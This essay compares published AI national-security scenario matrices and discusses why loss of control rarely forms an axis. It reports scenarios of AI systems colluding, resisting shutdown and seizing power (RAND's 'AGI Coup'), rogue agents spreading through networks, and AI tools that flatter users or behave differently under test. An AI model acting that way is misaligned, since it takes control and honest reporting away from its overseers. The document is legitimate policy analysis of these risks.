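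Both explanations fit the shrinking gap, and neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. Anthropic's argument for the importance of compute is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that Chinese executives complain of the shortage. But it is uncertain whether the shortage would produce a lead of one or two years, and a planner would want a scenario in which it doesn't.

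*AI 2027*, an online narrative about the approach to superintelligence, also splits the future into two endings, as Anthropic does. They are called "race" and "slowdown". Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, however, so it is closer to a forecast.

### What the two companies stand to gain

OpenAI's two axes measure the compute it builds and the AI it sells. In *Seizing the AI opportunity*, OpenAI asks the Trump administration to work with industry on building 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. It points out that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51. It also describes its Stargate data centres, which are to add nearly 7 gigawatts of compute and more than $400 billion in investment. In an infrastructure blueprint (2025), OpenAI likewise uses China's growing electricity supply to argue for construction in the US.

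A reader who accepts the scenario grid therefore has reasons to support what OpenAI wants, which is more power for data centres and more customers for American AI. But the grid would be weak lobbying for data centres alone, because in one quadrant the US has plenty of compute and still falls behind, and in another it builds slowly and stays ahead.

Anthropic's requests are more directly tied to its scenarios. It wants stricter controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors; a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which would protect its models from imitation; and government promotion of American AI abroad, which would enlarge its market. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper precautions. This argument could be correct even if Anthropic also profits from it.

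Neither set includes a future in which American companies are the problem, for instance because one loses control of a system it built. OpenAI's leaders do discuss other kinds of danger. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in October 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. OpenAI's matrix has no place for that outcome, because a scale from American to Chinese success can't represent one American firm disabling its American competitors' chips.

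However, commercial interest cannot fully explain the focus on China. Sullivan sells no AI, and he also made China one of his axes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and concentrates on US-China rivalry. Transformer argues that technology companies helped to spread the idea of an AI race in Washington, and reports that Palantir and the data company Scale won large government contracts in those years. Think tanks and officials may since have adopted the idea because it matches how their own field is organised.

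### Matrices from outside the superpowers

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026), presents scenarios for countries that build neither the best chips nor the best models. One axis is the speed of AI progress. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top systems are than cheap substitutes such as open-source models. The four scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

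Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. Companies with enormous compute keep improving their models, learn to block distillation, and leave everyone else behind. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration access. This had already happened on a small scale by the time the paper came out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the restrictions.

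The invented ministry's list of driving forces included whether Washington shares its best models with allies, but this ranked sixth and was dropped. Carnegie's second axis covers much of the same issue, because a country has less to fear from being cut off if it can use a cheap model almost as good as the best one. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy conclude that a position at some bottleneck in the AI supply chain would help a middle power in almost every future, and most of all in the dangerous ones. Their answer is more useful to allies because they chose an axis that describes the allies' problem.

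The Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the country's digital infrastructure authority commissioned another set of scenarios, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025). Its two main uncertainties are AI access and ubiquity. Access is the extent to which the Netherlands, the EU and the public can get advanced AI, for example through open-source models. Ubiquity covers how deeply AI enters daily life and whether agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals without step-by-step instructions, fulfils its promise.

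The workshop took place at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, with people from government, think tanks and the AI sector. *Scenarios for the Next Three to Five Years*, the methodological appendix to the institute's report, describes the four quadrants with nautical images. AI develops calmly in two of them. In one, the Netherlands misses the boat and has little access to AI. In the other, open-source models dominate, so the Dutch have strong AI but so does everyone else, including non-state actors. AI develops disruptively in the remaining two quadrants. Several countries have competitive models in one of these, and only the US and China do in the other.

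Participants also considered a third dimension, the availability of open-source models, which overlaps a good deal with access. The institute left out the first quadrant, which most resembles the present, and published the other three. The Detroit carmaker's matrix, by contrast, included the official future as one of its four quadrants.

In one published scenario, open models help fuel disinformation, cyberattacks and semi-autonomous terrorism. In another, from the Clingendael Institute's *Plausible Tomorrow 2*, Google's parent, Alphabet, makes a hostile bid for the patents and other intellectual property of an imaginary Dutch radar company, and the Dutch government panics and blocks the deal. Of these scenario sets, the one by Gomes and colleagues comes closest to making spread to non-state actors an axis, but it combines this with access for Dutch firms and ministries, even though a country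 could score high on one and low on the other.

The report mostly leaves out AI systems that escape human control. It explicitly excludes AGI from its scope, and one of its starting points is that "the real risk is not AI itself" but how people embed it in society. It does note that agentic systems are unpredictable. Less than a year later, the Carnegie matrix included a quadrant for the AGI optimists.

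At least one matrix from outside defence uses safety as an axis. In a paper for its Global Strategy Group, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD (2024)) crossed "safety and responsibility" with "inclusion and access". One scenario achieves both, one achieves neither, and the other two achieve one at the expense of the other. Both axes are policy goals more than uncertainties. The safety axis measures how much priority governments give to safe AI, which is related to loss of control but distinct from it, because governments could give safety high priority and still face an alignment failure.

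Examples from the armed forces are harder to find. *Navigating the Future* (Perța, 2025), written at the Romanian Land Forces Academy, uses a matrix with four scenarios for military AI: Optimistic Adoption, Risky Innovation, Controlled Progress and Technological Stagnation. The names suggest that the axes are the advance of the technology and the strength of its governance. The matrix is one academic's work, not a Romanian defence plan. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises NATO's long-range technology report for making too little use of foresight methods and for being opaque about its own methods. Defence ministries may well have secret AI matrices.

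### The sets side by side

RAND's eight futures relate centralised or decentralised AGI development to good or bad results for the United States. A Canadian workshop produced *AI National Security Scenarios*. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six critical uncertainties. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) plots five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development.

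In the table, "absent" means that the theme plays no part in the scenarios. "Not an axis" means that the theme is not one of the axes, though it may come up in the scenarios.

| Set | Axes or main variables | Scenarios | Loss of control | Non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brannen, OpenAI | US relative compute; US adoption and diffusion | 4 | Absent | Absent |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence or bounded AI; ease of catching up; whether China races | 8 | Inside scenarios | Inside scenarios |
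| Anthropic | US policy on Chinese access to compute and models | 2 | Absent | Absent, though the surrounding argument mentions misuse of open-weight models |
| Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie | Speed of progress; frontier premium | 4 | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| Gomes and colleagues, Clingendael | AI access; ubiquity | 4, of which 3 published | Not an axis; AGI out of scope | Part of the access axis, and inside a scenario |
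| OECD | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | 4 | Not an axis, but safety as a policy priority is one | Not an axis |
| Perța | Apparently technological advance and governance | 4 | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| RAND | Centralised or decentralised AGI development; outcome for the US | 8 | Not an axis | Inside scenarios |
| Özcan and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress; concentration of development | 5 | Not an axis | Not an axis |
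| Government Office for Science | Six critical uncertainties | 5 | No grid to compare | No grid to compare |
| *AI National Security Scenarios*, Canada | Paths of AI development | Several | Not an axis | Among the risks listed |
| CNAS | AGI taken as given; US–China competition | One premise | Not an axis | Not an axis |

Eight of these twelve sets place their scenarios on two or more axes. The most common axis is the speed or extent of AI progress. The position of the US or China also appears in several forms. Only OpenAI's set has an axis for compute, although Anthropic's single variable is largely about compute. None of the eight has an axis for loss of control, and only Clingendael's has one that partly covers non-state actors.

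"Rarely" is therefore a fair word for these sets, but they are weak evidence about the whole field. The sample is small and not random. It consists of public documents, mostly in English and from North America or Western Europe, and excludes classified ones. Even a random sample of eight would not settle the matter, because if one in five of all such matrices had an axis for loss of control, eight drawn at random would include none of those about 17% of the time.

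## What happens when the two axes are not independent

The ministry's two axes, capability pace and national lead, may affect each other. The same problem is easier to see in RAND's eight futures, where one axis, who gains power from AGI, depends partly on the other. RAND acknowledges the link, so its report is useful for seeing what planners lose and gain when they cross two axes that are not independent.

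### RAND's eight futures

RAND's first attempt, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), sorted four futures by who controls the development of AI: American companies, the US government, China, or an international consortium of governments and firms. It did not arrange them in a grid. The sequel, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025), assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

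The researchers began with academic work on AI and geopolitics but found little theory there, so they added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response. They listed the assumptions behind each future, as in assumption-based planning, an older RAND method for finding the beliefs a plan depends on.

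The drafts already sorted futures by outcome. Under "Governance Wins", the interview script listed one future in which people keep AGI in check and another in which they halt it. Under "Governance Loses", it listed a victory for AGI, dominance by one country or alliance, and anarchy among non-state actors. Many interviewees then said the outcome would depend on how centralised AGI development was. The outcome axis therefore seems to have come first, and the interviews supplied a driving force for the other axis.

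| | AGI empowers the US | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI disempowers both | AGI development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 2. Cold War 2 | 3. The Wild Frontier | 4. The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | 5. The New '90s | 6. Authoritarian Advantage | 7. The AGI Coup | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies restrict access to chips and adopt AGI faster. In the "Cold War 2" scenario, there are only two serious competitors because AGI stays expensive. China reaches rough parity with the United States, which loses its clear economic and military edge.

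In The New '90s, the United States leads by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. AI proves better at attack than defence, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits centralised governments. China exports surveillance systems and infrastructure while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States at home.

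Pavel and colleagues do not claim that their set of scenarios is complete. Some of their assumptions may prove false, and because they interviewed mainly AI experts, the scenarios may reflect those experts' technical focus and blind spots. They also considered a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but covered it only within the first two columns. This result may matter most to a medium-sized ally such as the invented ministry's country.

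### Who takes power in four of the stories

The four scenarios on the right side of the table are the ones where no state wins outright. Their labels are a poor guide to who ends up with power.

In The Wild Frontier, export controls fail and other producers learn to make advanced chips. Developers release powerful models openly, thieves steal others, or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Power passes to many states, companies and non-state groups. Some take more risks than the leading laboratories do, and their AI systems malfunction, perhaps damaging critical infrastructure, but do not rule. Governments weaken because they must deal with all of this at once.

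The AGI Coup is in the same column. In this scenario, a few rich companies race to build AGI and use it to speed up their own research. Their safeguards fail, and the AI systems coordinate with one another and become so essential that people cannot switch them off. A coalition of AGIs then becomes the dominant geopolitical actor. The scenario is in the row for a single leading actor, but it begins with several companies and states racing, and something like a single actor appears only after the takeover.

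Nobody takes power in The Corked Bottle. An AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that limits AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign the treaty but evade it, so they keep their positions and continue developing the technology, though more slowly. The column heading is too strong for this scenario. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as an end to development before AGI arrives, with no effect on geopolitics, but here development continues and the treaty changes relations between the two powers.

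Mushroom Cloud Computing does not show a halt either. The United States is pulling ahead, and China, which fears that it will fall behind for good, might respond by threatening Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The story ends with a growing danger of war, but the United States still leads and AI development continues. The reader has to supply the step that would cause a halt, in which a war destroys the chip factories or data centres that AGI would need.

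The third column thus includes both a world of many armed human groups and a world run by machines, because the axis measures how the United States and its adversaries fare, and they lose power in both worlds. A ministry would prepare for the first by spending on policing, cyber defence and infrastructure protection, and for the second by limiting how much authority it hands to AI systems.

### An outcome in place of a driving force

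A driving force shapes the future being studied, and an outcome is part of that future. RAND's first axis, centralisation, is mostly a driving force. It depends on how much computing power AGI requires, how strictly governments control chips and whether laboratories share their work. The second axis, who gains power, is an outcome. RAND calls it the "geopolitical outcome axis" and writes that the two axes "are not fully independent".

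The two axes influence each other. The number of developers affects which countries gain power, and powerful countries' decisions, such as export controls, affect the number of developers. Technical change can alter both. If training becomes cheaper, more groups can build powerful AI, and it becomes harder for the United States to dominate.

The scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" shows how the two axes can affect each other. It belongs to the row with many developers, but the United States gains partly because it and its allies deny chips and other inputs to their rivals. The same report says elsewhere that such controls tend to concentrate development among fewer actors. The policy that puts the scenario in the left-hand column may therefore also move it towards the lower row.

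The main problem with an outcome axis is that the result is fixed first and the writer has to find a cause for it. In The New '90s, foreign developers must trail behind, which could happen "for any number of reasons". The text gives three: American export controls keep China short of compute, strict security prevents theft, or foreign developers fail to find a technical route that needs less compute. Each points to a different policy. A minister can't use this scenario to test whether export controls work, as an engineer would test a model aeroplane in Ogilvy's wind tunnel, because an American win is already a premise of the scenario.

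Outcome axes have advantages. Policymakers care about end states, and a column headed "AGI disempowers both" draws a minister's attention to a result that a table of technical conditions might hide. The experts RAND interviewed objected to treating geopolitics as the United States either winning or losing, which helped produce the wider set of results. The AGI Coup therefore has its own cell, which it would not have in a grid of pace and national lead.

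The lists of assumptions partly compensate for the dependence between the axes. Pavel and colleagues write that The AGI Coup would require capable AI systems to develop harmful goals, human oversight and technical safeguards to fail, and the systems to collude and together be able to overthrow governments. A planner can work on each of these conditions separately. In Ramirez and Wilkinson's terms, RAND's columns work better as frames than as a grid, because they direct attention to different worries and do not measure anything on a scale.

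The ministry's own second axis has a milder form of the same fault, because "which state leads in 2032" is partly a result of chip supply, research talent and theft. Sullivan and Feldman get closer to a cause when they ask how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, since the answer would help explain why a state leads.

### The arithmetic of linked axes

Dependence also changes how likely each quadrant is. Suppose the ministry measures pace and the size of the American lead on continuous scales and believes the two are jointly normal, meaning they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. It splits each scale at its median, so high and low values are equally likely. If the factors are independent, each quadrant has a probability of one quarter.

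Now let r be the correlation between the factors, which runs from −1 to 1. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, derives the probability that both values fall below their medians, a result he traces to the mathematician Stieltjes in 1889:

P(both low) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

By symmetry, the quadrant where both factors are high has the same probability as the quadrant where both are low. The two mixed quadrants, where one factor is high and the other low, split the remainder equally, so each has probability 1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π).

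A plot of the two factors shows why. If they are independent, normal and on the same scale, the points form a round cloud, and each quadrant is a 90-degree wedge of it. A positive correlation stretches the cloud into an ellipse. Changing the coordinates makes it round again, but widens the wedges for the matching quadrants and narrows the mixed ones. At r = 0.5, each matching wedge is 120 degrees, a third of the circle, and each mixed wedge is 60 degrees, a sixth of it.

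| Correlation r | Each matching quadrant | Each mixed quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

If the ministry treats fast progress and a large American lead as the high ends of the two axes, then at a correlation of 0.5 "fast progress, large lead" and "slow progress, small lead" each have a probability of one third. "Fast progress, small lead" and "slow progress, large lead" each have a probability of one sixth. At a correlation of −0.5, the first two scenarios have a probability of one sixth each and the other two have one third each.

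The poles of the ministry's actual axis are "United States leads" and "China leads", which split it at the median only if the ministry thinks they are equally likely. If it gives a Chinese lead a 20% chance, both quadrants with a Chinese lead are unlikely even if the axes are independent. The formula does not capture this because it isolates the effect of dependence.

Choosing extreme poles makes that effect much larger. If r is again 0.5 and the poles are the top and bottom tenths of each scale, both factors land in the top tenth about 3.2% of the time, while the first lands in the top tenth and the second in the bottom tenth only about 0.07% of the time. A matching quadrant is then more than forty times as likely as a mixed one, compared with twice as likely when the scales are split at their medians. Independence therefore matters more when planners follow the usual advice to push the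 poles as far apart as plausibility allows.

Wright and Cairns's handbook includes a check that the workshop slides leave out, which Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) quote in *N-Factorial Scenarios*. If the team finds any of the four combinations implausible, the two factors are not independent. The team can then merge them into one axis and choose another factor from its ranked list for the second.

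The check catches only strong dependence. At a correlation of 0.5, each mixed quadrant has about a one in six chance, which few teams would call implausible. Even at 0.8, each has a one in ten chance. If the ministry followed the rule and merged pace and national lead into a single axis about how the race develops, the next factor on its list would be alignment failure.

### How pace and lead affect each other

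Nobody has a reliable estimate of the correlation between capability pace and national lead. At least five causal routes connect them, and they do not all work in the same direction.

Fast AI progress can go with a larger or smaller American lead, depending on how much that progress relies on compute. If it comes mainly from larger data centres, the United States benefits most because it has the most advanced chips. If it comes from training methods that need less compute, AI still improves quickly, but having more chips is less of an advantage. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories narrowing the gap through efficiency. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts do not think this fully explains the narrowing gap.

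Export controls affect the lead first. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) lists them, along with a crackdown on distillation, among the pressures that could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Their effect on pace is less clear. If Anthropic is right that a close race discourages precautions, a comfortable lead might let American companies slow down, and a large lead would then go with slower progress.

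Automated research has the opposite effect. In the ministry's first story, it widened the American lead. But it helps whichever country is ahead when automation begins, so it makes a large lead more likely, though not necessarily an American one.

Espionage and distillation make the follower's progress depend on the leader's. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, stolen secrets or distilled models. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The more China depends on American models, the more its own progress would slow. Today's gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap at a slower pace, which a planner has to estimate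 to fill in the slow quadrants.

The lead affects the pace through racing, because a narrow gap gives each government a reason to hurry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in RAND's exercises for officials and experts about the arrival of AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Exercises show what participants recommend rather than what governments do, but the United States and China both keep racing while voicing concern about the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

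A close race need not speed up development. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. When the model includes the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, conditions for cooperation can appear, so two well-matched rivals might slow down together.

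These routes can also follow one another. A narrow gap makes both countries hurry, hurrying brings automated research sooner, and automated research widens the gap. Pace and lead would be negatively correlated at the start of this sequence and positively correlated at the end, so a single value of r for 2032 cannot describe the whole sequence.

The two factors could be connected even if their correlation were near zero. Racing and automated research could both have strong effects that cancel out on average. All four quadrants would then be about equally likely, and the grid would pass a statistical test of independence. But a government that slowed its own laboratories would still change the lead, and one that tightened export controls might change the pace.

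### What a consistent story leaves out

Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, describe the causal linking of driving forces into plausible, consistent stories as the heart of the scenario process. So a team first picks two axes as if they were separate, then writes stories in which one driving force leads to another. The team thus reintroduces links between the axes within each quadrant, but nobody compares those links across the grid. One sub-group may assume that export controls hold China back, while another assumes that they push it to innovate.

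Postma and Liebl (2005) argue in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* that the Shell tradition's requirements of causality and consistency make it hard to handle a trend and its countertrend together, or trends nobody anticipated. Export controls, for example, may have both of the effects the two sub-groups assumed. American companies could also extend their lead in the most advanced models while cheap Chinese models take over everyday uses. A writer who has to place the world at one end of the lead axis will probably leave out one of those two trends. Postma and Liebl suggest several alternatives, including deliberately inconsistent scenarios that keep such "paradoxical" trends.

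If a team may combine any outcomes it likes, it can no longer tell a real tension from a mistake. A scenario in which export controls both slow and stimulate China makes sense, because the controls can reduce its supply of chips while increasing its incentive to do without them. But China can't depend entirely on copying American models and also be years ahead of them.

Derbyshire and Wright (2017) make a related complaint in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*. They say that scenario teams concentrate too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the agents or events that bring something about, and propose using his wider account of causation. For the ministry, an efficient cause would be a laboratory's decision to automate its research. Material causes, what a thing is made from, would include chips and electricity, and final causes, the purposes it serves,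 would include each government's wish to be first. Both kinds of cause affect the two axes, pace and lead, together. A team that looks only for triggering events could list separate triggers for each axis and miss these shared causes.

### When an unlikely quadrant still deserves a plan

Defenders of the grid can reasonably reply that a planner does not need four equally likely futures. RAND chose its scenarios for their impact, and a one-in-six chance of a Chinese lead during very fast progress would be reason enough for most defence ministries to prepare. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities among the typical errors of people who use scenarios. A team that merged its axes to remove the mixed quadrants could easily make that error, since at r = 0.5 those two quadrants hold a third of the probability.

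An unlikely quadrant still merits a separate plan if somebody can explain how it would come about, if the losses would be large, and if preparing for it requires something that the other quadrants do not. The ministry's quadrant in which progress is fast and China leads meets all three conditions. A Chinese laboratory could automate its research first, the ministry's short contracts would then do very badly, and preparing would require a national data centre, which takes years to build. The case for a separate plan is weaker for the quadrant in which progress is slow and the United States leads. The main loss there is an underused data centre, and the ministry could limit that loss by building in stages and stopping when progress slows.

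High stakes are not a reason to keep a quadrant that nothing could bring about. If nearly all of China's capability came from copying American systems, a long Chinese lead would be a contradiction rather than a neglected risk. To include it, the ministry would first have to change an assumption, for example by supposing that China had developed a new method of its own. The argument from high stakes also doesn't justify giving an unlikely quadrant the same weight as the others when choosing between plans.

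Some preparations do not depend on the odds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. The United States would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Measures like these are a sensible place to start for a ministry that cannot tell whether r is positive or negative.

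## Why alignment failure and AI agency rarely become axes

Writers on AI and national security often name loss of control as a danger but organise their analysis around something else. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. The first country to build AGI might gain a decisive "wonder weapon". Power might shift between countries more broadly, through their economies and armed forces. AGI might teach people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might become "artificial entities with agency", independent enough to count as actors in world politics. The race to AGI and its arrival might both make the world less stable.

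Agency has the same standing on this list as the other four problems, but the example Mitre chose for Congress was about capability. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A senator could answer that question without considering whether the model would follow instructions.

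The pattern is clearer in Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026). The paper describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow. But it divides the future into four phases according to which state has AGI: both are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it. An alignment failure could happen in more than one of these phases, but it does not mark the start of any. One of the paper's nine headline recommendations is an exercise to test when and how Washington might stop China from developing AGI. None of the nine mentions alignment failure, though talks with China and better tracking of AI systems could help prevent one.

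Authors seldom say why they left control off their axes, so most explanations are inferred. Planners' own writing directly supports two explanations. The first is that they are asking about the position of states, and the second is that they think control depends on how capable AI becomes.

### Questions about states

Planners score driving forces by their impact on a focal question, and in this field the question is usually how one state will fare against another. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives its subject as "the consequences of AI for relations between nations" and describes alignment and safety as matters that already occupy the large AI companies.

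The paper draws partly on interviews with senior national-security figures and lists twelve technical uncertainties that AI developers could help to resolve. These include whether computing power will become a decisive national resource, how far AI will lower the cost of cyber and biological attacks, and whether governments will still be able to keep secrets. None of the twelve concerns whether people will be able to control advanced AI. The paper mentions the risk that a state might lose control of its AI only in its survey of other people's work.

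Officials were also asking about states. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with President Biden's senior team came back to the subject of China.

The focal question is probably the main reason for the omissions, but it does not make them inevitable. RAND also asked about the rise and fall of nations, yet its futures include The AGI Coup. A slightly wider question makes control easier to include. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, defines national security to cover a country's citizens, economy and institutions. An AI system that harmed every country equally would still be a national-security problem under that definition, and the organisers made control one of their variables.

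### A future that is hard to believe or to plan for

Clients may also find the failure pole implausible. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. An official who hears both claims might dismiss a loss-of-control quadrant as one more exaggeration. This is an inference, because both interviewees were speaking about AI in general, not about scenarios.

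Disbelief is also a weaker explanation than it used to be. Mitre and Predd recall in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that ten years ago few people expected AGI in their lifetime, whereas policymakers around the world now have to consider it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol where policymakers discussed, among other things, how the government could prepare for loss of control. One of the hosts, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on this danger, so the meeting is stronger evidence that policymakers were willing to listen than that they were convinced.

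A year later, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). CNAS had published its report only weeks earlier, so readers' disbelief is unlikely to be the main reason for the report's state-based phases.

Planners might instead accept that control could fail but still see nothing useful to write in that quadrant. A RAND exercise shows how they could come to think this. In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, Predd and colleagues asked participants to act as the US president's top security advisers after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread through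 so many systems.

They still wanted the government to have fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan ready before any such crisis. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also think governments can prepare. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which they wrote for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, divides loss of control into degrees by severity and duration.

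The usual advice to choose extreme poles obscures the different degrees of loss of control. The extreme form is human extinction, after which a ministry could do nothing. A milder pole would give it a response to plan. If rogue software disabled the computers of hospitals and ports for three weeks, for example, the country would need paper records, staff who could work without AI, and somebody with the authority to disconnect networks.

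### Other places to put the danger

Papers that treat loss of control as a serious risk often place it somewhere other than on an axis. RAND made it an outcome, and CNAS made it one of several mechanisms. Anthropic ties safety to the result of the race because it expects the best chance of working with China on safety if the United States leads, but its two futures do not test whether that lead makes the world safer.

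Other planners, like the invented ministry, assume without saying so that AI systems do what their owners intend. A team can also treat a rogue AI as a wild card, an unlikely but very damaging event that planners add to a finished scenario to test a plan. It is hard to know how common these habits are, because planners don't write the assumption down and rarely publish the wild cards they use in closed workshops.

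Of these options, leaving the danger to an unstated assumption is the worst. If the ministry wrote "AI systems obey their owners" at the top of its matrix, a sceptical officer could ask what would happen if they did not. Without that line, readers may assume that the four quadrants cover every possible future.

### Control and capability

The second well-documented explanation is that control depends on capability. Sullivan and Feldman would add an axis for dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence looked achievable. *AI National Security Scenarios* explains this kind of ordering by saying that less capable systems are probably easier to control. If so, loss of control belongs mostly at the fast end of an axis for the pace of AI progress. A matrix with both axes would have a quadrant, slow progress with loss of control, that many people would find implausible.

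Planners apply this objection unevenly, since they often pair capability pace with national lead, and those also affect each other. Control can also fail at lower levels of capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives examples from existing technology, such as automated trading systems whose interactions set off sudden market swings, and AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

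An axis also has to represent something uncertain, and people on different sides of the AI debate may think they already know the answer. *Converging Risks* sorts them into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped. The "normal technology" camp compares it to electricity, which is powerful but manageable. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may escape human control.

Members of the first two camps would probably score loss of control to a superintelligence as too unlikely to plan for, while some in the third would score it as close to certain. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote up the Canadian workshop, think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. Either side could therefore set control aside as a predetermined element, though they disagree completely about the outcome. Only people with views in between, or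 a team that included both sides, would score it as highly uncertain.

In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. By then, even the people building the most advanced systems were not treating control as settled, so a ministry planning late that year would have good reason to call it uncertain.

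### AI agency without misalignment

AI agency and alignment failure can each occur without the other, though stories about rogue machines often combine them. Suppose a ministry summarises intelligence with an AI tool that was rewarded in training for reports that commanders like, and the tool learned to play down bad news. That is an alignment failure, even though the tool never acts on its own and a person makes every decision.

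Suppose two rival navies each have AI agents that defend their networks, and both sets of agents follow their instructions exactly. One side's agents probe a suspicious server, the other side's agents treat the probe as an attack, and within minutes each side's agents are disabling the other's communications. Neither navy's system is misaligned, but the agents have produced a crisis that no person chose. *Converging Risks* warns that systems that behave as intended in isolation can produce dangerous results when they interact.

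Agency can also grow slowly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe gradual disempowerment, in which each user still controls their AI system but competition pushes firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI. Eventually people no longer matter much to the economy or to politics. An axis for alignment failure would not capture this future, because every system in it could be doing what its user asked.

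Planners most likely leave agency off the axes because they treat only states as actors. The Federation of American Scientists lists agency first among the disagreements between the three camps. The mirage camp holds that only people act. The normal technology camp agrees, but adds that they often do so as part of a team or institution that has reorganised itself around AI. The autonomous power camp holds that AI systems may become actors themselves. People who reject that possibility will think worries about control "look overdrawn", while those who accept it will think ordinary plans against misuse are incomplete.

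This disagreement is well documented, but its effect on the choice of axes is an inference. The published scenario sets are consistent with that inference. The CNAS phases and Brannen's four futures for OpenAI have two main actors, the United States and China. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether China is racing but not what the AI systems are doing. The Canadian organisers made the number of actors a variable, but they counted only companies and governments.

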